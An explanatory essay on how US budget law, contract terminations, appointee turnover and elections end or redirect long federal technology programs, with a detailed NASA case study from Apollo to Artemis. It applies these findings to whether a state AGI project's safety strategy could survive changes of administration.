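# How changes of administration cancel or redirect long government technology programs, and what this means for a state AGI project

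## How a federal technology program is funded, staffed and directed

Large public technology programs in the United States, such as those to build reactors, spacecraft, particle accelerators and missile defenses, often take longer than one presidency. Congress votes on their funding every year, and the officials who set their goals leave when the president does. Some programs have survived several changes of administration largely intact, while others ended early or continued with a different goal.

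A state AGI project is a program that a government runs or directly controls to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive tasks. Proposals for one already exist, and it would be funded, staffed and directed in the same way as other federal technology programs. Could such a project keep a stable safety strategy from one administration to the next?

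### Authorization and appropriation

A federal program is normally based on two kinds of law. An authorization creates the program or permits it to exist, but doesn't fund it. An appropriation provides money to spend, usually for one fiscal year, which runs from October 1 to September 30. The Constitution requires only the appropriation. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, traces the separation between the two to rules that the House adopted in 1837 and the Senate in 1850.

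Congress may authorize a program and then fund it below the authorized level or not at all, even if the authorizing law specifies "not less than" some amount. The agency has no general power to make up the shortfall with money meant for other purposes. Its legal duties remain in force, so a program can still exist in law without the money to operate.

A lapse in the authorization does much less harm. If Congress appropriates money for a program whose authorization has expired, the agency may spend it, unless Congress has indicated that it wants the program to end. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes the budget for Congress, counts these cases every year. Its *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) matched 512 expired authorizations to $494 billion of appropriations for fiscal 2026, so an expired authorization is poor evidence that a program is about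 to end.

One Congress also cannot bind the next. Under the law that set up the Department of Energy, the department's appropriations "shall be subject to annual authorization", but Saturno explains that money Congress appropriates without that authorization is just as valid. Where two statutes truly conflict, the later one governs, even if it is only a few lines in a spending bill.

### The yearly budget

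The yearly funding cycle begins with the president's budget request to Congress, due by the first Monday in February. Subcommittees in each chamber then draft twelve spending bills (Saturno and Lynch, *The Appropriations Process*, 2023). The commerce, justice and science bill funds NASA, and the energy and water bill provides most of the Energy Department's money. Congress may change the president's request or ignore it. The 2027 request includes $350 billion for the Defense Department, which CBO describes as mainly for the defense industrial base and new technology, particularly drones and AI infrastructure. The department cannot spend that money unless Congress provides it by law.

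Congress often misses the October 1 deadline and passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded, usually at a rate based on the previous year's funding. Stopgaps have lasted 118 days on average before Congress finished the year's bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions*. Sometimes Congress never finishes them, and a continuing resolution covers some or all of the bills for the rest of the fiscal year. The Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions* lists four such cases since 2000, in fiscal years 2007, 2011, 2013 and 2025. If a stopgap lapses without new funding, the law requires agencies without money to cease operations, causing a government shutdown.

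A stopgap spending law disrupts a young technology program more than an old one. It typically bars activities that had no funding the year before, so a new project cannot start. A project whose budget was due to double gets roughly the same amount as the year before.

Congress can also make an appropriation available for several years, or until the agency has spent it, so money can remain available after the administration that signed for it leaves office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, examined the roughly $1 trillion in the 2023 appropriations act that agencies could still commit in fiscal 2026 or later. It found that about $20.9 billion of that, less than 2 percent, remained uncommitted on September 30, 2025.

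### Withholding money and ending contracts

Once Congress has appropriated money, the executive branch must generally spend it. Refusing to spend it, or delaying, is called impoundment. For most of the country's history, presidents impounded small sums without much protest; Thomas Jefferson reported in 1803 that he had not spent $50,000 appropriated for gunboats. Richard Nixon went further in the early 1970s and withheld money from programs he opposed. Congress responded by passing a law in 1974. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025) describes the law's history and terms.

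The act gives a president two lawful ways to withhold money, and both begin with a special message to Congress. A deferral delays spending until the end of the fiscal year at the latest. A rescission cancels the money permanently, and only Congress can enact one. The president may withhold the money for 45 days of continuous session while Congress considers the proposal, but must then release it to the agency unless Congress has voted to cancel it. GAO (2025) counted 243 special messages since 1974, from presidents of both parties. GAO held in a legal decision, *Impoundment Control Act* (2018), that the president has no unilateral authority to impound money. The executive branch does not regard GAO's opinions as binding, and recent disputes have gone to the courts.

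A president who cannot withhold a program's money may still be able to stop its work, because private companies do much of it under contract. Most federal contracts let the government end them early "when it is in the Government's interest", which is called termination for convenience. The company then receives a settlement. The Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government’s Convenience* lists the usual parts: payment for finished work, the costs of preparing for the rest, the costs of winding down, and some profit on the work done. The company gets no profit on the canceled work. Settlements range from nothing to billions of dollars, but generally cannot exceed the contract price. Agencies must usually set money aside for them in advance.

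Agencies routinely end contracts early, but how much this saves is less clear. According to GAO's *What Happens When a Government Contract is Terminated?* (2025), agencies reported ending nearly 40,000 contracts in fiscal 2024. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ended 438 contracts, wholly or in part, between January 20 and September 30, 2025. It announced that its terminations might avoid $10.5 billion in costs, but that figure assumed DHS would otherwise have spent the maximum possible. GAO's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations* found that DHS had committed about $1.67 billion to the 438 contracts before ending them and had since released a net $92 million (less than 6 percent). The net amount may still change because contractors generally have a year to file claims.

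Termination costs give a program only modest protection. GAO has found that they are generally too small, by themselves, to justify continuing a contract that an agency would otherwise end. Ending a program's contracts also does not legally end the program. In 2010 an appropriations act barred NASA from using its funds to terminate any part of Constellation, a program to return astronauts to the Moon. NASA still ended contracts for the program, and GAO concluded that this did not violate the ban.

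### What a president can order, and who leaves with a president

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote, and the next president can revoke it just as easily. It directs how agencies use the powers and money they already have. In early 2025, the president ordered agencies to review their contracts and end those that did not fit the administration's policies. Another order turned an existing digital-services office into the Department of Government Efficiency, and another began a rewrite of the government's purchasing rules.

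A president cannot provide new money by executive order. Saturno notes that under House rules, an executive order does not count as an authorization for spending unless it derives from a statute. A president could plausibly create an AGI office by order, using existing agencies' staff and funds as far as those agencies' laws allow. Only a statute could give that office its own appropriation, a Senate-confirmed head, or duties that the next president could not simply withdraw.

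Presidents also direct programs through their political appointees, who normally leave when the president does. A president has more than 4,000 such posts to fill. According to *Presidential appointments are hard to track* (2024), by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service, 1,340 posts officially require Senate confirmation. Recent presidents have filled slightly more than 1,200 of them, including agency heads.

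Most other appointees belong to two classes that do not need Senate confirmation. Non-career members of the Senior Executive Service manage agencies from just below the top, and Schedule C appointees range from junior assistants to chiefs of staff. *Quick exits*, the latest count by the Partnership for Public Service, found 2,928 appointees in these classes on July 31, 2026, the most in at least 40 years. The previous high was 2,531, under Bill Clinton. Government Executive (2026) put the number at about 2,570 in January 2026, some 800 more than Joe Biden had at the same point in his term.

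Career staff, whom agencies hire on merit, stay when administrations change and retain much of a program's technical knowledge. Since 2026, though, some career jobs have been in a class called Schedule Policy/Career, where employees lack the normal protection from dismissal.

### The calendar of a turnover

A new president has about eleven weeks between the election in early November and the inauguration on January 20. The incoming team can choose people and plan reviews during that time, but it cannot direct any agency. The Partnership for Public Service counted 163 appointees announced by Donald Trump's team by Inauguration Day in 2025, compared with 230 for Joe Biden and 130 for Barack Obama at the same stage. All three totals are small next to the 4,000 posts to be filled, and 118 of Trump's 163 appointees still needed Senate approval.

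The new leadership then reviews existing policy and decides what to keep. On February 26, 2025, five weeks into the term, Trump ordered a review of contracts across the government. DHS began its own review in March and sorted more than 17,000 contracts by how much its mission depended on them.

A new president's first budget request is due twelve to eighteen days after the inauguration, though it is sometimes late. It covers the fiscal year that begins that October. Until then, the program runs on whatever Congress provides for the current fiscal year. In 2025, that was a full-year continuing resolution, which became law on March 15 and covered all twelve annual appropriations bills.

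A new administration can stop work within weeks, but it may wait a year for the first regular appropriation that responds to its own budget request. Fiscal 2026 began on October 1, 2025, and DHS had ended its 438 contracts before then. On November 12, the energy and water bill had passed only the House, and the House's science bill had not advanced beyond committee (CBO, 2026). Both were law by February 3, 2026, about a year after the inauguration (CBO, 2026).

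A twelve-year program that starts in January 2029 will go through three presidential elections, in 2032, 2036 and 2040, and six House elections, one in every even year from 2030 to 2040. A different starting year gives the same count. Congress must also fund the program in twelve successive budgets, unless it provides some of the money in advance. An election may return the same president or the same majority, but at least one change of president is certain over twelve years, because the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice and nobody can serve that long.

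### Four events that are easy to confuse

A federal technology program can end because of a change in Congress as well as a change of president. A change of president alters the budget request, the executive orders and the appointees all at once, but not the appropriation already in force. A change in Congress alters who writes the next appropriation, and it can happen halfway through a president's term, while the same officials are running the program.

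An agency's spending rules can change when its head is replaced, even without an election. In June 2025 the secretary of homeland security announced that she would personally approve every commitment of $100,000 or more. Her successor, under the same president, withdrew the rule on April 1, 2026, and raised the threshold for senior review to $25 million.

An administration can also reverse its own decisions. DHS built a payment-checking tool in spring 2025 to carry out a presidential order, then dropped it in May 2026, saying its ordinary controls were good enough. A new secretary had arrived in between, and it is hard to say how much that mattered. Real cases often have mixed causes like this, but telling the causes apart still matters for anyone who wants to protect a program, because a fixed term for the agency head does not protect it from a hostile House, and money voted years ahead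 does not stop a president from changing its purpose.

### Cancellation, redirection and the safety strategy

Cancellation ends a program before it has met its stated goal. Redirection changes the program's goal or design while its organization and budget continue. Cancellation is usually easy to see, in a spending bill with no money for the program or a batch of termination notices. Redirection can go almost unnoticed because the agency keeps its name and most of its staff, and its budget may even grow.

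A state AGI project may be more likely to be redirected than cancelled. A new administration that thinks AGI is valuable has a reason to keep funding the project, but it may disagree with its predecessor about how carefully to proceed. That disagreement would affect the project's safety strategy, meaning its rules on testing, risk thresholds, pauses, oversight and security, and the staff and money to carry them out.

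Testing rules set which tests an AI system must pass and whether it must pass them during training, before the project's own staff use it, or before anyone else does. A risk threshold is a level of capability or a kind of behavior, chosen in advance, that triggers stricter safeguards. One example would be the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Rules on pauses specify who may halt training or use, what evidence they need, and under what conditions it can restart. Oversight rules determine who outside the project sees the test results and what they can do about them. Security measures must prevent thieves from copying the system and keep the system inside the computers meant to contain it.

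An AGI project's safety measures may have different legal bases. Congress could set a risk threshold by statute, a president by executive order, or an agency head by memo, as with the DHS spending rule that lasted less than ten months. Testers' salaries would normally depend on the yearly appropriation, and a contractor's safety duties would depend on a contract that the government can end. A new administration could therefore keep every written rule but not replace testers who quit, without changing the project's total budget.

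## How often federal programs end, and whether elections end them

Of the agencies inside the cabinet departments in 1923, 27 (about 15 percent) had disappeared by 1973, according to *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Herbert Kaufman, 1976). The study tested political scientists' long-held assumption that federal agencies almost never close.

David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found a much higher termination rate. Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of federal agencies, to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. Lewis gives this as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

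The two results are easier to compare as hazard rates, meaning the chance that an agency will end in a given year if it has survived until then. Lewis's agencies had existed for a combined 6,550 years, so 251 endings give an average hazard rate of about 3.8 percent a year. Kaufman's figures imply about 0.3 percent. If those rates stayed constant, 63 percent of Lewis's agencies would survive twelve years, compared with 96 percent of Kaufman's.

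Much of the gap comes from the two having counted different agencies. An agency that opened in 1935 and closed in 1946 appears in neither of Kaufman's two lists, so his method missed many of the shortest-lived agencies. He also left out independent agencies, which sit outside the cabinet departments and may be easier to close.

Kaufman and Lewis also defined death differently. In *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues note that Kaufman counted an agency as dead only when the boundary around its group of people disappeared. Lewis also counted an agency as dead if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff carried on some of the work. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Some of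 Lewis's deaths are therefore closer to redirections than to cancellations, and his death rate is probably too high to use as a cancellation rate. His sample is still the better guide for a new program, because it includes agencies that died young.

Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of death rates in whole populations of organizations, 21 of which passed the review's tests for bias and outliers. The US federal government had the highest average death rates, followed by private companies. That ranking depends on what counts as a death, since a company that goes bankrupt and an agency that merges into another end in different ways.

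An agency can also outlive many of its programs. *After Enactment* (2010), by Berry, Burden and Howell, tracked programs rather than agencies. It examined all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003 and found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. This sample may be more relevant to technology programs than Lewis's, which excludes research institutions such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and any program too small for the *Manual*.

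### Hostile presidents and hostile Congresses

Lewis also tested whether politics affected the hazard. For each year of an agency's life, he recorded whether the president came from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency began. He did the same for the House majority. He then used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the hazard at any given age:

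h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at age t, each x is a factor such as a hostile president, and each β is the size of that factor's effect. For a hostile president β was 0.52, which raises the hazard by about 67 percent, so a yearly risk of 3 percent would become 5 percent.

A hostile House majority had a much weaker effect by itself. It mattered most when the same party also held the White House, because the agency's opponents then needed less help from its supporters. Lewis reports that a complete turnover of this kind raises the hazard by 236 percent. Part of that increase comes from unified government, in which one party holds both the presidency and Congress, because unified government raises the hazard even when the agency's own party is in charge. His coefficients imply that the hazard is about 2.8 times as high under unified government by the other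 party as under unified government by the party that created the agency.

Elections raised the hazard of termination, and so did war, which more than doubled it, probably because presidents rearrange the government in order to fight. Agencies created by statute faced about half the hazard of those created by executive action.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used a revised version of the same data to find the age at which agencies are most at risk. They expected the risk to rise and then fall as an agency ages. One older theory held that it falls steadily as the agency gains allies, and another implied that it rises because the coalition that created the agency gradually breaks up. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, politicians learn about an agency from rare events such as scandals and disasters. Closing the agency is costly and practically irreversible,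 so politicians wait until they have seen enough failures to justify it, which may never happen if the agency rarely fails.

Of the 398 agencies in the revised data, 227 had ended by 1997, and an agency's risk of ending rose and then fell as it aged. The timing of the peak is less certain, because Carpenter and Lewis put it at five years in their abstract and at twelve in their conclusion. If a project starts with a president's term, its fifth year is the first after the next presidential election. That overlap probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the risk still rose and fell after they controlled for changes of party. In a study of 142 independent agencies, Kuipers and colleagues also found signs that agencies were especially vulnerable in "adolescence", when pressure from the surrounding population of organizations seemed to matter most.

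Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's hazard of closure was more than 60 percent higher under unified government than under divided government. They also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was large, which is surprising because politicians usually defend closures as a way to save money. Their explanation is that a closure often costs money at first, because the government has to help or pay off departing employees, move the remaining duties elsewhere, and sometimes promise other spending to win votes.

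The evidence on programs suggests that Congress matters more. Berry, Burden and Howell found that programs changed or ended more often when control of Congress switched parties. Program deaths spiked in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency, but Republicans also took control of the Senate that year, so it is unclear how much of the spike was due to the president. Lewis's weak result for the House may be compatible with Berry, Burden and Howell's finding, because presidents had special powers to reorganize agencies for much of the period he studied, whereas most programs need money from Congress every year.

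### Protecting a program from its next owners

If elections endanger programs, the people who create them have a reason to prepare for electoral defeat. The political scientist Terry Moe made this argument in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989). As Lewis summarizes it, a group in power expects it may lose power later, so it uses its authority to insulate a new agency from its successors. This insulation also restricts the agency's own managers, because a detailed procedure that stops a hostile director from weakening a test may also stop a competent one from improving it.

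An example with invented numbers shows when a group should protect its program from its successors. Suppose they would certainly dismantle an unprotected program, and the group would then lose 50 units of value. Protecting the program makes the work slower and less effective, which loses the group 12 units. If the group has a 40 percent chance of losing power, its expected loss without protection is 0.4 × 50 = 20 units, so protection is worthwhile. At a 20 percent chance, the expected loss is 10 units, so the group does better to leave the program unprotected. The break-even probability is 12 ÷ 50, or 24 percent.

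That assumes the protection prevents the entire loss. If it would prevent only half, its benefit at a 40 percent chance of defeat falls from 20 units to 10, which is less than it costs.

The calculation also treats the successor's behavior as fixed. Rui de Figueiredo modeled groups that compete for power repeatedly and can respond to each other's behavior in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002). In a 2001 working paper with nearly the same title, he objected that earlier theories ignored differences in the groups' electoral prospects. A group that expects to govern half the time has different incentives from one that expects to govern almost always.

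De Figueiredo's result depends partly on veto points, the places in a political system where someone can block a change. When there are few, a new government can easily dismantle what it inherits. He found that in these systems, rival groups are most likely to cooperate when they are most uncertain about who will govern. In the simple calculation, by contrast, a greater chance of defeat only makes protection more attractive.

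Another example, with invented numbers, shows why two parties might leave each other's programs alone. Each party gains 10 units for every term its programs survive under the other party, and loses 4 for every term it governs and tolerates the other's programs. If each expects to govern half the time, a truce gains each party an average of 5 units per term and loses it 2. A party that expects to govern 80 percent of the time gains 2 units and loses 3.2, so it has no reason to keep the truce. Even in the balanced case, the party in office must care enough about future terms to resist dismantling its rival's programs now.

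A successor has more trouble removing protection in a system with many veto points, such as the United States. By the first calculation, protection should appeal most to a group that rarely wins power, since its opponents will run the program for most of the program's life. A group that expects to stay in power would mainly be restricting itself by protecting the program.

Lewis's findings raise a problem for any such strategy, because if the next government can close the agency, it can remove the protective structure too. Insulation might still help, and Carpenter and Lewis note that some insulated agencies have lasted longer than others.

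A program's supporters may not be able to get the protection they want. Scheffler (2024) describes "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, where getting the law passed conflicted with making it last. The act survived several attempts to overturn it, but Congress and the courts repealed or scaled back several of its most consequential provisions, some before they had taken effect. A study that counted only whole programs would miss these losses. It could also miss the loss of a state AGI project's safety strategy if the project kept its name and budget.

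### How risk builds up over several changes

Even a modest risk at each change of administration becomes large over several changes. If we assume, for illustration, that each new administration has a 20 percent chance of reversing a project's safety strategy, the strategy has about a 51 percent chance of surviving three changes (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That chance would be about 73 percent if the risk were 10 percent each time, and about 34 percent if it were 30 percent.

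To have a 90 percent chance of surviving all three changes, the strategy would need a risk of no more than about 3.5 percent at each. This assumes the risks are equal and independent, which they may not be. A strategy that survives one hostile administration might gain defenders and become safer, as older agencies did in Carpenter and Lewis's data. But the calculation leaves out reversals by the administration that wrote the strategy.

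### Did the election end it, or had it already failed?

Failing programs are also among the easiest to cut. In the summer of 1989, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised savings and loan institutions and had just presided over the savings and loan crisis. That crisis may explain the decision better than the change of president a few months earlier, when George H. W. Bush took office.

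The official reason for closing an agency sometimes leaves out politics. In 1995 the new Republican majority in Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology. Republican leaders presented the closure as a budget cut. Carpenter and Lewis report that many Republicans also resented the office for expanding into subjects such as health care, an expansion the previous Democratic majority had tolerated.

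Failure and politics can also both affect what happens to a program. In the early 1950s, both parties agreed that outsiders had too much influence over loans from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Democrats mainly wanted to put it under a single administrator, while Republicans wanted to abolish it. The scandal made some response likely, but which one depended on which party was in power.

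Neither Lewis nor Carpenter and Lewis had a direct measure of how well each agency performed. They controlled for other factors, including war, unemployment and whether a statute had created the agency. Carpenter and Lewis predicted that closures would follow soon after visible failures, but they did not test this and suggested that later researchers could collect data on scandals, congressional hearings and news reports.

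If agencies fail equally often under friendly and hostile presidents, the missing data should not have led Lewis to overestimate the effect of a hostile president by much. But failure and turnover may be linked. Voters may reject a party partly because its programs have gone badly, which leaves the next president with weak programs to cut. A hostile president may also cause failure by appointing poor managers or leaving posts empty, so that the agency looks incompetent by the time Congress closes it.

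The statistics therefore show that programs are more likely to end after certain political changes, but not how many would have survived without those changes. In an individual case, the order of events can help show whether the program would have ended anyway. If costs were out of control and supporters had begun to abandon the program before the election, the new administration may have ended a program that was already close to collapse.

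## Presidential reviews and budget requests: human spaceflight from Apollo to Artemis

Since 1969, at least five presidents have tried to give American human spaceflight a new goal, and NASA has outlasted all of those goals. A new president typically asks outsiders to review the program, announces a new direction in a budget request, and then bargains with Congress, which often saves part of what the president wanted to end. The best-documented example is Constellation, the Moon program that Barack Obama moved to cancel in 2010.

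### From Apollo to the Moon plan of 2004

Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, six months before the first Moon landing. A task group under his vice president, Spiro Agnew, proposed a space station, a reusable shuttle and eventually a flight to Mars. Nixon approved only the shuttle, in 1972, which could reach Earth orbit but not the Moon. NASA had already dropped the last three planned Apollo landings to save money, and the sixth and final landing took place that December.

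Apollo had met its goal of landing a person on the Moon and bringing them home, so its end wasn't a cancellation in the usual sense. NASA's budget had also been falling since the mid-1960s, under Lyndon Johnson. Nixon's more lasting decision was to build the Shuttle, which flew until 2011. No astronaut traveled to the Moon again until April 2026.

George H. W. Bush tried to revive the goal of sending astronauts to the Moon in July 1989, on the twentieth anniversary of the first landing. His Space Exploration Initiative would have returned astronauts to the Moon to stay, and then sent them on to Mars. Cost estimates reached hundreds of billions of dollars, and Congress refused most of the money. Bill Clinton therefore had little to cancel when he took office. His administration concentrated on the space station, which the House narrowly voted to keep in 1993.

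The next attempt followed the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts in 2003. Smith (2011), in *NASA's Project Constellation and the Future of Human Spaceflight*, traces Constellation to a speech on January 14, 2004, in which George W. Bush told NASA to return people to the Moon by 2020 and someday send them to Mars. Congress endorsed the plan under Republican control in 2005 and under Democratic control in 2008.

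Constellation needed two new rockets. Ares I would launch the Orion capsule with its crew, and the much larger Ares V would launch a lunar lander called Altair. The two spacecraft would dock in Earth orbit and fly to the Moon, where Orion would stay in orbit while Altair took the crew to the surface and back. By the time Obama took office, NASA had main contractors for Ares I and Orion, but it never chose one for Altair.

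### How Constellation ended

Obama's first budget request, for fiscal 2010, kept the goal of reaching the Moon by 2020 but proposed cutting NASA's exploration budget by more than $3 billion over five years, compared with the plan he had inherited. It also announced an independent review of human spaceflight. *NASA's Fiscal Year 2011 Budget Request and Issues* (2010), a hearing briefing paper from the House Committee on Science and Technology, describes both the request and the review.

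Norman Augustine, a retired Lockheed Martin executive, chaired the review. His committee reported in October 2009 that human spaceflight was on an "unsustainable trajectory". It found that meaningful exploration beyond low Earth orbit was "not viable" under the 2010 budget plan, but would be possible with about $3 billion more a year, after inflation. The committee's charter barred it from making recommendations, so it set out options and left the choice to the president.

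Obama's cut explains only part of that gap. Spread evenly over five years, it came to roughly $0.6 billion a year, about a fifth of the extra money the committee said was needed. Before the committee reported, GAO's *Constellation Program Cost and Schedule Will Remain Uncertain* had warned that NASA still needed a sound business case for Ares I and Orion, with firm requirements, mature technologies, a realistic cost estimate, and enough money and time.

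Augustine's report reached Congress late in the yearly budget cycle, and Congress wanted time to consider it. In December 2009 it added a provision to the 2010 appropriations act that prohibited NASA from terminating Constellation until a later appropriations act allowed it. The lawmakers who negotiated the bill said that Congress had authorized and funded the program for four years, and that it was too early to change it without a real proposal from the administration.

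On February 1, 2010, in his budget request for fiscal 2011, Obama asked Congress to end Constellation, on which NASA had already spent about $9 billion. He requested $2.5 billion over two years, mainly to close the program out, and $6 billion over five years to help private companies develop spacecraft that could carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Obama was redirecting the agency as well as cancelling a program, since NASA's total budget would rise by 1.5 percent, to $19 billion.

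The request surprised Congress. According to Smith, nearly all members of the committees responsible for NASA doubted that private companies were ready to carry astronauts. The only vocal supporter among them was Dana Rohrabacher, a conservative Republican. The House Committee on Science and Technology pointed out that the Augustine committee had called for a government fallback in case the companies failed, and that the request didn't include one. The request also gave no destination or date for human exploration beyond Earth orbit. In a speech on April 15, 2010, Obama said he wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid by 2025.

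In October 2010, Congress passed a compromise NASA authorization act. Private companies and NASA would both develop ways to carry crews to Earth orbit, and NASA would also build a heavy rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), and a crew capsule for longer journeys. The act directed NASA to build on the work already done for Constellation and the Shuttle.

But the rider was still in force, because only an appropriations act could lift it and Congress had not finished one for 2011. NASA's inspector general warned in January 2011 that, unless Congress acted, the agency would unnecessarily spend $215 million on Constellation by the end of February and $575 million by the end of September. Several stopgap spending laws left the ban in place before the last one, signed on April 15, 2011, removed it. Constellation officially ended more than 14 months after Obama's request and almost 27 months after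 his inauguration.

The rider delayed Obama's decision without reversing it, and the delay gave Congress time to negotiate over what would replace Constellation.

### A failing program corrected, or years of work lost

Constellation probably could not have succeeded as planned. GAO and the Augustine committee both found serious problems, and the program's funding shortfall was much larger than Obama's cut. NASA had no contractor for the lander a decade before the planned landing. According to GAO, the Augustine committee concluded that the program would not return people to the Moon within any reasonable time or at any affordable cost.

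The opposing argument is that the program was short of money, and a president who wanted a Moon landing could have asked for more. Obama instead requested $4.3 billion for exploration in fiscal 2011, $1.8 billion less than he had planned for that year twelve months earlier. The country had already spent $9 billion on the program, and both parties had endorsed the goal. NASA had also successfully tested the first stage of Ares I in September 2009, a month before the committee reported.

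Later events gave some support to each side. NASA estimated in 2010 that private crew flights would begin by 2016, but SpaceX did not launch astronauts until May 2020. As members of Congress had feared, American astronauts depended on Russian spacecraft for almost nine years after the Shuttle retired. It is unclear whether Ares I would have shortened that gap. But the members who doubted that private companies could carry astronauts were wrong.

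The evidence that Constellation could not reach the Moon by 2020 on its budget is stronger than the evidence that cancelling it was the best response. A review panel can establish the first point, but whether to pay more, accept a later date or give up the goal was a political choice that the panel's charter left to the president.

A new president could use a similar review to weaken an AGI project's safety strategy. The president could shorten the project's deadline and then ask a panel whether the existing tests fit the new schedule. If the panel honestly answered that they do not, the administration could present the finding as a technical reason to drop some of the tests. Outsiders would need to compare the old and new deadlines to see how much of the problem the president had created. Similarly, the figures for Obama's cut show that most of Constellation's shortfall had other causes.

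### What survived, and what happened to the asteroid

Some of the $9 billion spent on Constellation remained useful because Orion survived. In May 2011, NASA confirmed that it would use Orion as the capsule Congress had ordered. NASA's early designs for the new heavy rocket combined parts of Ares and the Shuttle. Congress had therefore saved much of Constellation's engineering, but not the lander or a date for reaching the Moon.

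The NASA Authorization Act of 2010 may have recreated Constellation's main problem, a mismatch between the program's goals and its funding. In January 2011, NASA told Congress that none of the rocket and capsule designs it had examined could meet both the budget and the schedule in the act. The program went ahead, and its rocket, the Space Launch System, first flew in late 2022.

In 2013, NASA revised the asteroid mission so that a robotic spacecraft would bring asteroid material into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts would visit it in Orion. In 2017, Donald Trump's first budget request proposed ending the mission, and that December he directed NASA to return to the Moon. Orion, first planned for Moon missions and then reassigned to the asteroid mission, was again meant for the Moon. It carried a crew around the Moon in April 2026, more than 22 years after Bush's speech.

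### Artemis and the president who kept it

Trump's new Moon program became Artemis. In March 2019, Vice President Mike Pence announced that astronauts would land near the Moon's south pole in 2024. NASA was already building SLS and Orion under the 2010 act, according to SpacePolicyOnline.com's *NASA Makes a "Course Correction" for the Artemis Program*. The agency added spacesuits, a landing system and Gateway, a small space station in lunar orbit where astronauts would transfer between Orion and the landers.

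Joe Biden, a Democrat, took office in January 2021 and continued the program. NASA hired SpaceX that year to build a lunar lander. In 2023 it hired Blue Origin to build a second, having waited because Congress did not at first provide enough money for two, according to *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026). Artemis kept its name, goal and main hardware through the change of party, although Lewis had found agencies more likely to end under a president of the other party.

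Several things may have helped Artemis survive the change of administration in 2021. The rocket and capsule had been authorized by law before Trump took office, and both were well advanced by 2021. Other countries had agreed to build parts of Gateway. Rivalry with China gave politicians in both parties a reason to want an American landing. It is hard to say how much each factor mattered, because all of them were present at once.

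Artemis also retained some unrealistic deadlines. NASA originally planned to have Gateway's first parts ready in 2024, in case the first landing crew needed to dock there. In 2021 it signed a fixed-price contract with Northrop Grumman for HALO, Gateway's living quarters, with launch readiness targeted for November 2024. Multiple schedule analyses had already put the chance of meeting that date below 1 percent. Two years later, an independent review board put the chance of meeting the next target, October 2025, at zero. The board warned that the program's "lack of schedule realism may be driving suboptimal engineering decisions". These findings appear in the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026).

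The 2024 landing date would have fallen within a second consecutive Trump term. The current target, 2028, is the last full year of the term he is serving now. Bush's target of 2020 and Obama's of 2025 both fell years after they had to leave office. The next president can easily abandon a distant date, while a date within the president's own term can put pressure on engineers to take shortcuts. An AGI project with a deadline set by the electoral calendar would face the same pressure, and testing would be an obvious thing to shorten.

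### The changes of 2026

Jared Isaacman, a billionaire who had flown in space twice, became NASA's administrator in December 2025. That month Trump signed an executive order that called for a return to the Moon and a lasting presence there. On February 27, 2026, Isaacman announced a new plan for Artemis. NASA (2026) described the plan as a way to fly more often and land on the Moon at least once a year from 2028.

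The Artemis III crew was going to make the program's first landing. It will now stay in Earth orbit in 2027 and practice docking Orion with one or both of the private landers. Artemis IV will attempt the landing in 2028. NASA also gave up the more powerful versions of SLS that the 2010 act had called for. It cancelled a new upper stage and left a second launch tower without a purpose when the tower was about 90 percent complete, according to NASASpaceflight (2026).

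In March, NASA said it would "pause Gateway in its current form" and build a base on the Moon's surface instead. It promised to reuse suitable equipment and draw on its partners' existing commitments. The foreign agencies that had agreed to build parts of the station in return for astronaut seats had to negotiate where their hardware would go.

The inspector general examined four systems that NASA had decided to cancel or repurpose. The combined value of their contracts rose from about $2.8 billion at the start to $5.9 billion by the time work stopped. These figures are contract values, not the amounts NASA had spent or lost.

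| System | Original contract value | Value when work stopped | Original delivery date | Inspector general's projected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration Upper Stage | $962 million | almost $2 billion | March 2021 | November 2028 |
| Universal Stage Adapter | $131 million | almost $353 million | August 2021 | May 2030 |
| Mobile Launcher 2 (the tower) | $383 million | almost $1.6 billion | March 2023 | December 2026 |
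| HALO | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion | May 2025 | July 2031 |

The adapter would have connected the new upper stage to Orion. The HALO figure starts with the 2021 contract because an earlier $187 million award covered only the module's preliminary design.

The NASA Office of Inspector General projected that all four systems would have arrived later than their contracts required, and that the upper stage, adapter and tower would have cost more. It blamed both the contractors and NASA, which had ordered the tower while the upper stage that required it was still early in design. The tower would also have needed one to two years of testing after delivery. The office did not have enough data to project a final cost for HALO, which had widespread corrosion in its main structure.

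As with Constellation, the new leadership stopped work that was already in trouble. But the 2026 changes, unlike Constellation's cancellation, followed the arrival of a new administrator under the same president, who had begun Artemis in his first term. During that term, NASA had also chosen the company to build HALO.

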